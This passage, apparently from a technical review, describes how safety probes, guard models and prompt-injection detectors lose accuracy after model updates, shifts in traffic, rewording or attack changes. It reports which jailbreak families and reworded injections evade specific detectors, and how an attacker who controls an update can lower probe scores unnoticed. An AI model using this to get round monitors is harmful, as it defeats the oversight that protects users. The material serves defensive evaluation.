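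They compared it with the AUROC rule in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which counts a probe as stale if its AUROC started at 0.75 or higher and then either fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. None of the 18 cells is stale by this rule. The comparison used the nine first-phase cells at every second network layer, for a total of 156 cases. A case counted as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or at least halved.

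| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated false-positive rate (*G*) | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count of stored prompts over the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The AUROC rule raised no false alarms but missed nearly all the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two distributions, here the scores of harmless prompts before and after the update. It caught slightly more damage than *G*, but it also flagged almost half of the undamaged cases, because a gap anywhere in the distribution can trigger it, even among scores far below the threshold. Even the direct count makes mistakes, since only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts score above the old threshold and a few prompts crossing it can double or halve the count.

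Similarity between the two models' activations was also a poor guide. On a standard index where 1 means the activations are identical up to rotation and scaling, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.993 at every network layer tested, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

All the label-free checks use only harmless prompts, so they can miss changes that affect only harmful ones. To demonstrate this, Shire and Kim acted as an attacker who controls the update and trained updates to lower the probe's scores on one category of harmful prompts while leaving everything else unchanged. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five such updates cut detection by at least ten percentage points without triggering either *G* or the AUROC rule. A check using a small set of labelled harmful prompts, which were not used in the training, caught all three. However, they designed this check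 after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker has tried to get around it.

### Why simulated drift gives the opposite result

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, appeared to show that tiny changes to a model also ruin a classifier's ranking. The researchers trained a linear classifier to spot toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces to represent a text. They then froze the classifier and tested it on embeddings with random noise added, which simulated a model update instead of a real one. At a noise level of 0.02, which they equate with turning each embedding by about one degree, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance.

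The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. A developer monitoring average confidence would have seen a modest drop even though the classifier had stopped working.

The two experiments give different ranking results because they move the scores in different ways. Sahoo and colleagues added separate random noise for each comment, so toxic and harmless comments swapped places in the ranking. In the previous section's example, where harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones 3, adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUROC at 0.983. Adding a separate random number to each score, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, lowers it to 0.75, and a standard deviation of 10 lowers it to 0.58. A real update applies the same new weights to every prompt, so the scores of similar prompts tend to move together. The two-moment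 model works because much of that movement is common to all harmless prompts.

The simulated noise also turns the embeddings by much more than one degree. The embeddings have length 1, and the smaller model's have 896 entries. The formula in the paper's appendix adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every entry, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, and is nearly at right angles to the embedding. Adding it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. The angle would be about one degree if the whole noise vector had a length of 0.02.

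Real updates can turn activations just as far without harming the ranking. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a distilled model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. In the distilled models, the activations for individual prompts turned by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, based on the reported cosine similarities. Across all eight successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

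A linear probe's scores can stay the same even when an update moves the activations a long way. If it moves them by a vector *d*, the score of a probe with weights *w* changes by *w* · *d*. This change is zero when *d* is at right angles to *w*, however long *d* is. Activations with thousands of dimensions can move in many directions at right angles to *w*.

Tsatsos tested whether some of the rotation was in directions the old probes do not read. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two equal round clouds and rotation were the only cause of loss, an old probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation available in the new model, where θ is the angle of rotation. For the distilled models, this predicts 82% to 86%. The old probes kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that some of the rotation was in such directions.

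The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold instead of calibrating one, so these figures don't measure drift from a chosen false-positive rate. But they are consistent with Shire and Kim's finding that a probe can still rank prompts well while its false-positive rate drifts.

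One simulated result is hard to explain. Sahoo and colleagues report that adding the same fixed vector to every embedding also cut the AUROC to around 0.5 at the highest setting. Adding one vector to every input shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking that AUROC measures. They then rescaled each embedding to length 1, which could change the ranking, but they explain the collapse only for random noise.

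They acknowledge that real updates may drift differently, and studies of real updates do not support their claim that a shift of a degree or two can destroy a classifier. Their warning about confidence still stands, because a linear classifier gives high confidence to any score far from its boundary, even when the score is on the wrong side. They also report that toxic and harmless comments were about 20% harder to separate in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model. However, the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so size could explain the difference. In all eight of Tsatsos's matched pairs, new probes trained on the successor scored slightly higher than the original probes had on the base model.

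### Updates that do damage ranking

Some real updates harm the ranking too. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes and updated the models in 12 ways. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources. The other seven were forms of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. With six network layers and five probes for each combination, the study has 2,520 results.

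Quantization did little harm to the probes. Between 0.8% and 3.3% of them lost 0.05 or more of AUROC, depending on the method, and none ended below 0.70. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% lost that much and about one in seven ended below 0.70. The worst results came from fine-tuning on top of a quantized model, where 54% lost at least 0.05. Results were almost the same whether the added weights were merged into the model or kept separate, so the damage came from the fine-tuning itself rather than from how the model was served.

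What a probe was meant to detect mattered as much as the kind of update. Large drops occurred in 57% of the results for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for distinguishing unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information, which may have disturbed the activations that the personal-data probes read. The results also come from only two models and a few fine-tuning runs, so the 2,520 results amount to far fewer independent tests.

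Even here, AUROC understated the operational loss. For probes that detect harmful requests, AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, while detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of ten percentage points. Resetting the threshold would not recover those ten points, because both detection rates were measured at a 1% false-positive rate, but training a new probe usually would. In a check of 42 cases, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the fine-tuned models still separated the two kinds of prompt, but along a direction that the old probes did not measure.

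Nobody has established why Duan found so many damaged rankings and Shire and Kim found so few. In nine LoRA fine-tunes that Shire and Kim ran themselves, the median fall in AUROC at the chosen network layer was about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's study. Shire and Kim averaged activations over the whole prompt and chose the best network layer, while Duan used the last token's activations at six fixed depths. The choice of network layer cannot fully explain the difference, because when Shire and Kim read every second layer, the AUROC rule flagged only two of 156 cases. The studies also used different models, data and training.

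The content of the fine-tuning also affects the threshold. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and on two collections of safety examples. For the same number of training steps, safety training moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target as general instruction training did, measured on a logarithmic scale. After 25 steps on one of the safety collections, the rate at the worst network layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. They ran each kind of training only once. If the pattern holds, an update meant to make a model safer could be among the most disruptive to its safety probe.

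A developer with many probes may not be able to test them all at once. Duan trained a program to predict how much an update would damage a probe's performance, using information available before the updated model is tested, such as the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. Its predictions ranked the results better than simple averages did, even for types of update absent from its training data. Duan recommends using it to decide which probes to test first, not to replace testing.

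### How much of the protection belongs to the layer

The model also refuses some requests itself, so a new model that refuses more or less than the old one changes the total protection, even if the safety layer scores every request as before. Suppose the layer blocks 70% of attacks and the old model refuses 90% of those that get through, so 3% of attacks succeed. If the new model refuses only 60% of those that get through, 12% succeed.

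Anyone who runs the system can easily separate the guard's refusals from the model's. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a guard placed in front of the model replaces the answer with a fixed message whenever it blocks a request. The number of those messages is the number of refusals by the guard, and the remaining refusals come from the model. They used this method on a text-reading guard in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests per test.

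When the requests arrived as disguised text, the guard blocked 28 to 30 of the 100, which was 41% to 45% of all refusals, and the models refused another 34 to 44. When the requests arrived as images, the guard blocked none because it reads only text, so every refusal came from the model. In a third version, the testers gave the guard the original of each disguised request, which no deployed guard would receive. It blocked 98 of the 100, which was 99% of all refusals.

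Without the guard, the model might still have refused some of the blocked requests, so the guard's share of refusals can overstate the harm it prevents. With disguised text, the guard blocked 28 to 30% of requests, but adding it lowered the attack success rate by only 9 to 20 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also put the same guards in front of models with different refusal behavior. The table shows what share of the harmful requests in images succeeded.

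| Model | No guard | Text-only guards | Guard that also reads images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Pixtral 12B | 60% | 59% to 61% | 2% |

A developer who tested a text-only guard only with Qwen3-VL would see 4% of attacks succeed and might credit the guard. If the developer then replaced the model with Pixtral and kept the guard, about 60% of the same attacks would succeed, because the guard was not stopping them with either model. The guard that reads images kept the success rate low for both models, but a test on Qwen3-VL alone would have shown it to be only slightly better than the other guards.

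Changing the model can also change a filter's measured performance in a misleading way. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested automated attacks against several models and checked the prompts and answers with the same set of filters. Without a filter, one attack succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral 7B and 6% against Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Guard, an open filter, flagged 81% of Mistral's answers to that attack but only 16% of Llama's, because most of Llama's answers were harmless. Counting prompts and answers together, the filter let through 28% of the exchanges with Llama and 13% of those with Mistral. By that measure, the filter looks worse with the safer model, even though at most 6% of the attacks on Llama could have done any harm.

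Some safeguards depend on the model still more directly, because they change its input or how it answers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B and on Llama 2 7B Chat, which has stronger refusal training. One safeguard sends the model several slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the answers. It lowered the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 65% on Vicuna but gave no measurable benefit on Llama 2, even when the two systems received identical prompts.

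## Experiments that keep the model and change the traffic or the attacks

A safety layer can fail without any change to the model if users start asking for different things or attackers change their methods. Tehabsim and colleagues measured both effects by running five detectors on four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four of the detectors use the model's internals: a linear probe and three research methods called MTK, GradSafe and HiddenDetect. The fifth, a simple baseline, measures only the text's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard for a language model to predict. The attacks came from 12 families of published jailbreaks.

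### Thresholds from curated prompts

Each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, and the detector was then tested on the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. Depending on the model, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these harmless prompts, the linear probe 12.4% to 19.8%, GradSafe 7.8% to 30.4% and perplexity 12.2% to 17.4%. Only HiddenDetect stayed fairly close to the 5% target, at 2.6% to 9.8%.

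Each threshold was set using 200 Dolly prompts, so a rate of up to about 9% could be due to chance, but 16 of the 20 results are higher than that. MTK flagged fewer harmless prompts when its threshold was set using an equally small sample of ToxicChat, so the small sample does not explain the gap. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 results exceeded 5%. Removing the WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Real users' harmless prompts tend to score higher than Dolly's. MTK and the probe also used some Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which may have widened the gap for those two.

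A developer would soon notice a layer that flags a quarter of harmless prompts. Setting the threshold on Dolly also inflates the detection rate, which is harder to notice. On Llama 2, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged over the 12 families, with the Dolly threshold, but 57.0% with a threshold set on ToxicChat. The linear probe on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. A developer who reports the 5% of harmless prompts flagged on Dolly next to the 96.5% of attacks caught is reporting two rates that MTK never achieves together on real traffic. On ToxicChat, it can flag about 5% of harmless prompts and catch 57% of attacks, or flag about 24% and catch 96.5%.

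### Attack families that fall below the threshold

Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also revealed large differences in detection rate between attack families, which the average had hidden. The table gives some of MTK's results after the reset. The SAA family attaches a machine-generated string to a harmful request, the Zulu family translates the request, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates automatically.

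| Model | Attack family | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | AutoDAN | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| Llama 2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | SAA | 0.981 | 100% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |

The other internal detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, the detector caught under 20% of at least one sizeable family despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 on that family.

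Tehabsim and colleagues attached the published strings to 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3, compared with 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests without the strings. The low SAA figures therefore do not come from an unusual choice of harmful request.

MTK's detection rate for SAA on Llama 2 is also very sensitive to the threshold. At the threshold that flags 5.4% of harmless prompts (27 of the 500 in the test set), MTK catches 11.4% of these attacks. At a slightly lower threshold, which flags 7.6% of harmless prompts (38 of 500), it catches all of them.

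An edge like this appears when the attacks in a family all score about the same. Suppose every attack had the same score, and 5.8% of harmless prompts scored higher. A random attack would then outscore a random harmless prompt 94.2% of the time, so the AUROC would be 0.942, the value measured for SAA. The detection rate would be zero at any threshold that flags less than 5.8% of harmless prompts and 100% at any threshold that flags more. If the attack scores and harmless scores instead followed normal distributions of equal width with the same AUROC, a threshold that flags 5.4% of harmless prompts would catch about 73% of attacks. The published SAA prompts probably have similar scores because they repeat one request with different strings attached.

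A layer that operates near such an edge can stop catching a whole attack family after a very small drift. If its false-positive rate fell from 7.6% to 5.4%, users would see slightly fewer needless blocks. Shire and Kim's check for model updates wouldn't raise an alarm either, because it does so only when the estimated rate doubles or halves.

At a stricter limit of 1% false positives, the best average detection rate of any internal detector on any model was only 41.6%, for the linear probe on Llama 3. MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study on that same model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. No internal detector caught more than 10% of SAA attacks on any model. The perplexity baseline caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, because the machine-generated strings look nothing like normal text, but it averaged at most 17% across the 12 families. A crude text check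 can therefore catch attacks that a more sophisticated detector misses, even if it performs poorly overall.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that detection at low false-positive rates also depends heavily on the test set. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on new prompts from the same sources and on three collections from other sources. One of these collections pairs attacks with harmless prompts that contain words attackers typically use. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over three training runs.

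| Detector | Familiar sources | Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Injections and harmless lookalikes | Standard injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 28% | 11% | 23% | 4% |
| Frozen sentence embeddings | 51% | 19% | 1% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 55% | 44% | 11% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 74% | 34% | 35% | 10% |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models that read text but do not write it. The best detector differs between columns, and DeBERTa's 74% falls to 10% on the standard benchmark. An off-the-shelf scanner from the toolkit LLM Guard caught none of the attacks among lookalikes at a 1% budget and 0.3% at a 5% budget. On the standard benchmark, it outperformed the trained detectors it was compared with at both budgets.

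These figures are rough. The familiar test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive limit allows no false positives. DeBERTa's result on the lookalikes had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between training runs. Akinrele and Gowda also set the threshold for each detection rate using the test set's own scores. A deployed layer has to use a threshold chosen beforehand, which may not produce a 1% false-positive rate on new traffic.

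### Changing the examples behind the scores

Some detectors depend on stored examples as well as a threshold. MTK holds 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful. At each of several network layers, it sorts them by their distance from the new prompt and calculates

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σⱼ mⱼ

where *k* is the number of nearby harmless examples it uses, and *m*ⱼ is the number of harmful examples that are closer than the *j*th harmless one. This is the average position of the *k* nearest harmless examples in the sorted list. If the three closest examples are harmless, harmful and harmless, and *k* is 2, the harmless ones are in positions 1 and 3, and *r* is 2.

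MTK then flags prompts whose *r* values form an unusual pattern across the network layers. It detects prompts that differ from ordinary harmless ones, which is not quite the same as detecting harm. On three of the four models, SAA attacks had fewer harmful examples nearby than harmless prompts did.

To test how much the stored examples matter, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful ones with SAA-style prompts that were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They refitted the detector each time and reset its threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate. Each cell of the table shows the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other 11 families.

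| Model | Original examples | Ordinary replacements | SAA-style replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4% / 61% | 0% / 56% | 71% / 56% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% / 79% | 0.2% / 79% | 100% / 73% |
| Vicuna | 1% / 56% | 1% / 56% | 100% / 49% |
| Mistral | 44% / 47% | 36% / 42% | 32% / 10% |

The new examples raised SAA detection from almost zero to 100% on Llama 3 and Vicuna, but detection of the other families fell by six or seven percentage points. On Llama 2, detection of the other families was no lower than in the control. On Mistral, SAA detection did not improve, and average detection of the other families was 10%, compared with 42% in the control.

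A developer who discovers a new attack will naturally add examples of it to the layer and check that the layer now catches it. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the layer would pass that check completely, but the developer would not see that it had become worse at detecting other attacks. The false-positive rate would not reveal this either, because the developer resets it to 5% after the change. To find the loss, the developer would have to retest every attack family. The experiment covers one detector and one attack family, so it cannot show how common such trade-offs are.

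When Tehabsim and colleagues randomly drew new reference prompts for Mistral and kept the test prompts the same, SAA detection varied from 0% to 100%. They also compared the published version of MTK with 50 random configurations, and by average AUROC it ranked second on Llama 2 and first on the other three models. They do not suggest a reason, but rebuilding MTK with a new random draw will probably produce a somewhat worse detector than the published one.

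### Misses that look like safe verdicts

When a detector misses an attack, its score might be just under the threshold or close to zero. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured which happens in three released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark of direct attacks, where the malicious instruction stands alone, and kept that threshold for other kinds of input. Some of these inputs were documents with a hidden instruction. In one group the instruction added harmful content such as a scam, and in the other it hijacked the model's task without sounding harmful.

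| Share of attacks missed | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Document with harmful content | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Document with hijacked task | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 14% | 1% | 8% |

All three did well on jailbreak prompts, which resemble what their makers built them to catch. They missed most of the hijacking attacks. They also missed over half of the direct attacks, so the threshold was already too high to catch most attacks in the benchmark it came from.

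Each detector outputs *p*, its stated probability that the input is an attack. Biswas defines severity as the average of 1 − *p* over the set *M* of missed attacks:

S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ), for every i in M

A severity of 1 means that the detector gave every missed attack a zero probability of being an attack. The measured severities were all between 0.99 and 1.00, but they could not have been lower than 0.972, because a missed attack always scores below the threshold and the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028. Biswas acknowledges this floor and adds better evidence. The missed attacks' average scores were between 0.001 and 0.007, at most about half the relevant threshold, so most misses were not close calls.

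This is a problem for cascades like the one Kramár and colleagues built, where a probe that uses little compute passes only uncertain cases on to a language model. If the probe scores an attack too low for it to count as uncertain, the language model is never run on it.

Biswas also tested whether the document attacks worked by running them against two small open models with no other defence, and slightly over 40% succeeded. The attacks that the two larger detectors missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught, so these detectors were not missing mainly weak attacks.

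### Why an average calibration score hides the problem

In this study, calibration means the accuracy of the stated probabilities, not the choice of a threshold. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups inputs with similar scores. It is the average gap between each group's mean stated probability and its actual share of attacks, with larger groups given more weight.

Harmless inputs dominate that average. The test on documents with harmful content had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that gave every input a probability of zero would catch no attacks, and its error on the attacks alone would be 1. Its pooled error would be only 60/838, or 0.072, because it would be right about all the harmless documents. With 100,000 harmless documents instead of 778, its pooled error would be 0.0006.

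The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a pooled error of 0.062 on this test and an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. Biswas uses this as the main example of a detector that passes a standard audit while being badly wrong about attacks. But at its very low threshold, it still caught 78% of them. The smaller version had similar errors, 0.066 pooled and 0.982 on attacks alone, but caught only 10%. To learn which detector gives more protection, a developer has to compare detection rates at the thresholds in use. Severity is useful for the narrower purpose of deciding whether a second check on uncertain cases would recover the misses.

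Resetting the threshold did not fix these detectors. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of harmless documents, and its AUROC on the document attacks was below 0.5, so harmless documents tended to score higher than attacks. When Biswas raised its threshold to bring false positives back to 1%, it missed 98–99% of attacks, up from 65–69%.

A fourth detector, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters prompted to judge whether an input contained an injection, failed differently. It missed 80% of the hijacking attacks but had an AUROC of 0.909 on them, and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so there was room to lower its threshold. Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong, which is plausible but unproven because the study does not report how many attacks the detector catches after the threshold is reset. A high AUROC does not guarantee that it would catch most of them.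 MTK had a higher AUROC on SAA attacks against Llama 2 but caught only 11% of them with a correctly set threshold.

### Attacks that change over months

The studies so far compare one fixed collection with another. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) followed jailbreaks through most of 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on the first month's data to detect jailbreaks, then tested it on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The final rate is still low, but it is more than 25 times the initial rate.

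The detector in this study was a research model and much of the attack traffic was simulated, although Biswas cites the work as a study of deployed filters. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a public website. The researchers used the site's vote counts to estimate how popular each template was on a given day, then attached harmful requests to the templates. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The study is good evidence that ordinary changes in which jailbreaks are popular can make a fixed detector less effective, but it does not measure how fast a production filter decays today.

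Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as retraining on human labels, because popular jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the old detector to detect most of the new ones. However, the initial detector had to be good. When only the first week of data had human labels, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by one that was never retrained.

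Self-training also cannot improve a detector's performance on attacks it misses entirely. Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, and counted only the attempts that produced harmful answers. The self-trained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A separate method, which tests whether the wording of a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. This method is slower and makes more mistakes on familiar jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new attacks for human analysts.

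### Detectors that follow the wording

A detector can do well in tests by learning the style of the test data instead of the signs of an attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 attacks and harmless prompts, and trained linear probes on them. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it.

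Many of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by recognizing the dataset. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source from the model's activations was right 96.6% of the time. To find out how much the attack probes relied on recognizing datasets, Fomin broke the activations into simpler features and retrained with each dataset removed. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features depended on a particular dataset being present. Several standard remedies, such as reweighting the training data, failed to close the gap.

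Biswas found a similar weakness by varying the content and position of injected instructions separately. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 when they were inside an ordinary document. Meaningless padding of the same length did not lower the scores, so the ordinary text caused the drop. Prompt-Guard-2 gave these instructions scores near zero in both positions because it reacts mainly to harmful wording.

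An attacker can exploit this. When Biswas had a language model reword 91 injections to sound innocuous, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 99% of them instead of 59%. But the attacks' success rate against the target model also fell from 38% to 15%, so counting only missed prompts would overstate the damage.

Rewording a chatbot's answer can change a guard model's verdict even when nobody is trying to evade it. Pinneri and Louizos (*Guarding the Meaning*, 2025) had a language model rephrase chatbot answers without changing their meaning, then ran the versions through six open guard models. One guard model gave two differently worded refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41, which fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

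Rewording changed unsafe ratings far more often than safe ones. Of the answers that a guard first rated clearly unsafe, between 36% and 75% had a rewording that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers it first rated clearly safe had a rewording that it rated unsafe, so a developer who tested rewording only on harmless traffic would conclude that the guards were stable. The true rates may be lower, because the model that screened the rewordings sometimes accepted pairs with different meanings. In a check against human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the study's standard for similarity, although a much stricter setting raised this to 92%.

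Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give all versions of an answer the same score. When the target was the average of the versions' scores, the guards became more consistent, partly because they rated more answers safe, and their accuracy fell. A more cautious target reduced the average flip rate by 45% to 81% and slightly improved accuracy for five of the six guards.

### Small models and published attacks

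Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the four chat models in the calibration study date from 2023 and 2024. Current production layers combine several checks and probably catch far more than any one of these detectors. The same problems also appear in larger models, though. Fomin found the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets in four models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes for Gemini performed poorly on inputs much longer than those they were trained on, and had to design new kinds of probe for long inputs.

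The attacks bias the results in the other direction. Tehabsim and colleagues used published prompts that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so attackers who can probe a layer and adjust would probably do better against it. Missed prompts are also not always harmful. Of 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, the team found that only three contained help that someone could act on. Biswas's document tests are narrow too, with 210 attacks from one source and a median input of 19 tokens, much shorter than most real documents.

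### Which failures a new threshold can fix

The failures in these experiments fall into four types, which need different tests and different repairs.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Test that reveals it | Effect of resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative harmless data | Real harmless traffic scores higher or lower than the sample that set the threshold | False-positive rate on real traffic | Restores the false-positive rate, and may lower detection |
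| Uneven coverage | Some attack families score below the threshold while others score well above it | Detection rate for each family | Helps only if the family sits just below the threshold |
| Confident misses | Attacks score as low as ordinary harmless requests | Scores of labelled attacks that got through | Little, because catching them means flagging much harmless traffic |
| Dependence on surface wording | The score follows phrasing or the style of a dataset | Reworded attacks, and tests on datasets left out of training | Little, because the detector has learned the wrong signs |

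One attack can belong to several types. Hijacking instructions hidden in documents are a poorly covered family, and the detectors miss them with high confidence, at least partly because their wording is harmless. SAA on Llama 2 is only a coverage problem, since its scores lie just below the threshold and a slightly lower threshold would catch the whole family with a small increase in false positives.

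A developer should also set the threshold on real traffic before measuring detection for each attack family. If the threshold comes from unrepresentative prompts, the layer may flag several times as many harmless requests as intended, and the extra flags make its coverage of attacks look better than it is.

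## Tests of ways to hold behaviour constant between releases

Operators often use separate thresholds for blocking and for alerts, and other teams may have written their own rules around the classifier's scores. When a new release changes the scores, someone has to find and correct all of these thresholds and rules. Berlin's method, published in July 2026, avoids this by converting every release's scores to one fixed scale, using only harmless samples.

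### One scale for every release

The method turns the classifier's raw score into a calibrated score between 0 and 1, which has the same meaning in every release:

| Calibrated score | Share of harmless requests that reach it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |

Between these points the scale follows the logarithm of the rate, so a score of 0.40 corresponds to about 0.3%.

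To build the conversion for a new release, the developer scores a sample of harmless requests and sorts the scores. Each score then gets a label, which estimates the share of future harmless requests that will reach it. For the *k*th highest of *n* scores, the label is

(k − 0.3175) / (n + 0.365)

The simpler label *k*/*n* would be slightly too high. A new request's score can fall in any of *n* + 1 places among *n* existing scores, so the average rate is *k*/(*n* + 1). Berlin's formula approximates the median rate instead. For the tenth highest of 1,000 scores, it gives 0.968%, while *k*/*n* gives 1%. This difference is much smaller than the sampling error.

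The developer then draws a line through the labelled scores, reads off the raw score for each of about 10,000 rates, and pairs it with the calibrated score for that rate. These pairs form a lookup table of under 200 kilobytes. For rates too low for the sample to measure, the method extends the line from the two highest scores, which adds no evidence about how often harmless requests score that high.

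Suppose harmless requests have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on release A, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on release B. Attacks have a mean score of 3 on A and 3.5 on B, with the same standard deviations. The operator raises an alert at a calibrated score of 0.30 and blocks at 0.50.

| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score that triggers an alert | 2.33 | 3.29 |
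| Raw score that triggers a block | 3.09 | 4.21 |
| Harmless requests at or above the alert score | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Attacks at or above the alert score | 75% | 57% |
| Attacks blocked | 46% | 28% |

A request with a raw score of 3.3 has a calibrated score of 0.56 on release A, so the layer blocks it. On release B, the same raw score converts to 0.30 and only triggers an alert. If the operator had kept blocking at a raw score of 3.09, release B would have blocked 1.5% of harmless requests, 15 times as many as intended. The conversion prevents that, but the layer now blocks 28% of attacks instead of 46%, and the operator cannot see this change in its rules or false-positive rates.

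Berlin tested the method on credit card fraud rather than on a language model's safety layer. He used 59,706 legitimate transactions to build the conversion and 139,315 others to check it. For targets of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the measured false-positive rates were 10.05%, 1.02%, 0.1005% and 0.0093%. The last rate is based on only 13 flagged transactions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. Berlin notes that 24 of the transactions used to build the conversion shared the highest score, so any threshold would flag either none of that group or at least 0.04% of it. This conflicts with his results table, which lists a rate of 0.01% for the same group.

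The close match at the higher rates is good evidence that the conversion works when the harmless data stay the same. But both groups were random parts of one dataset, and Berlin used a single fraud detector. He did not test whether the rates hold when one release replaces another.

### Four repairs after a model update

Shire and Kim tested this for a single threshold, using real model updates. They took the nine first-phase cells from their experiments and tried four repairs that need no new labels. The table shows the false-positive rate after each repair as a multiple of the target.

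| Repair | False-positive rate ÷ target |
|---|---|
| New threshold from stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
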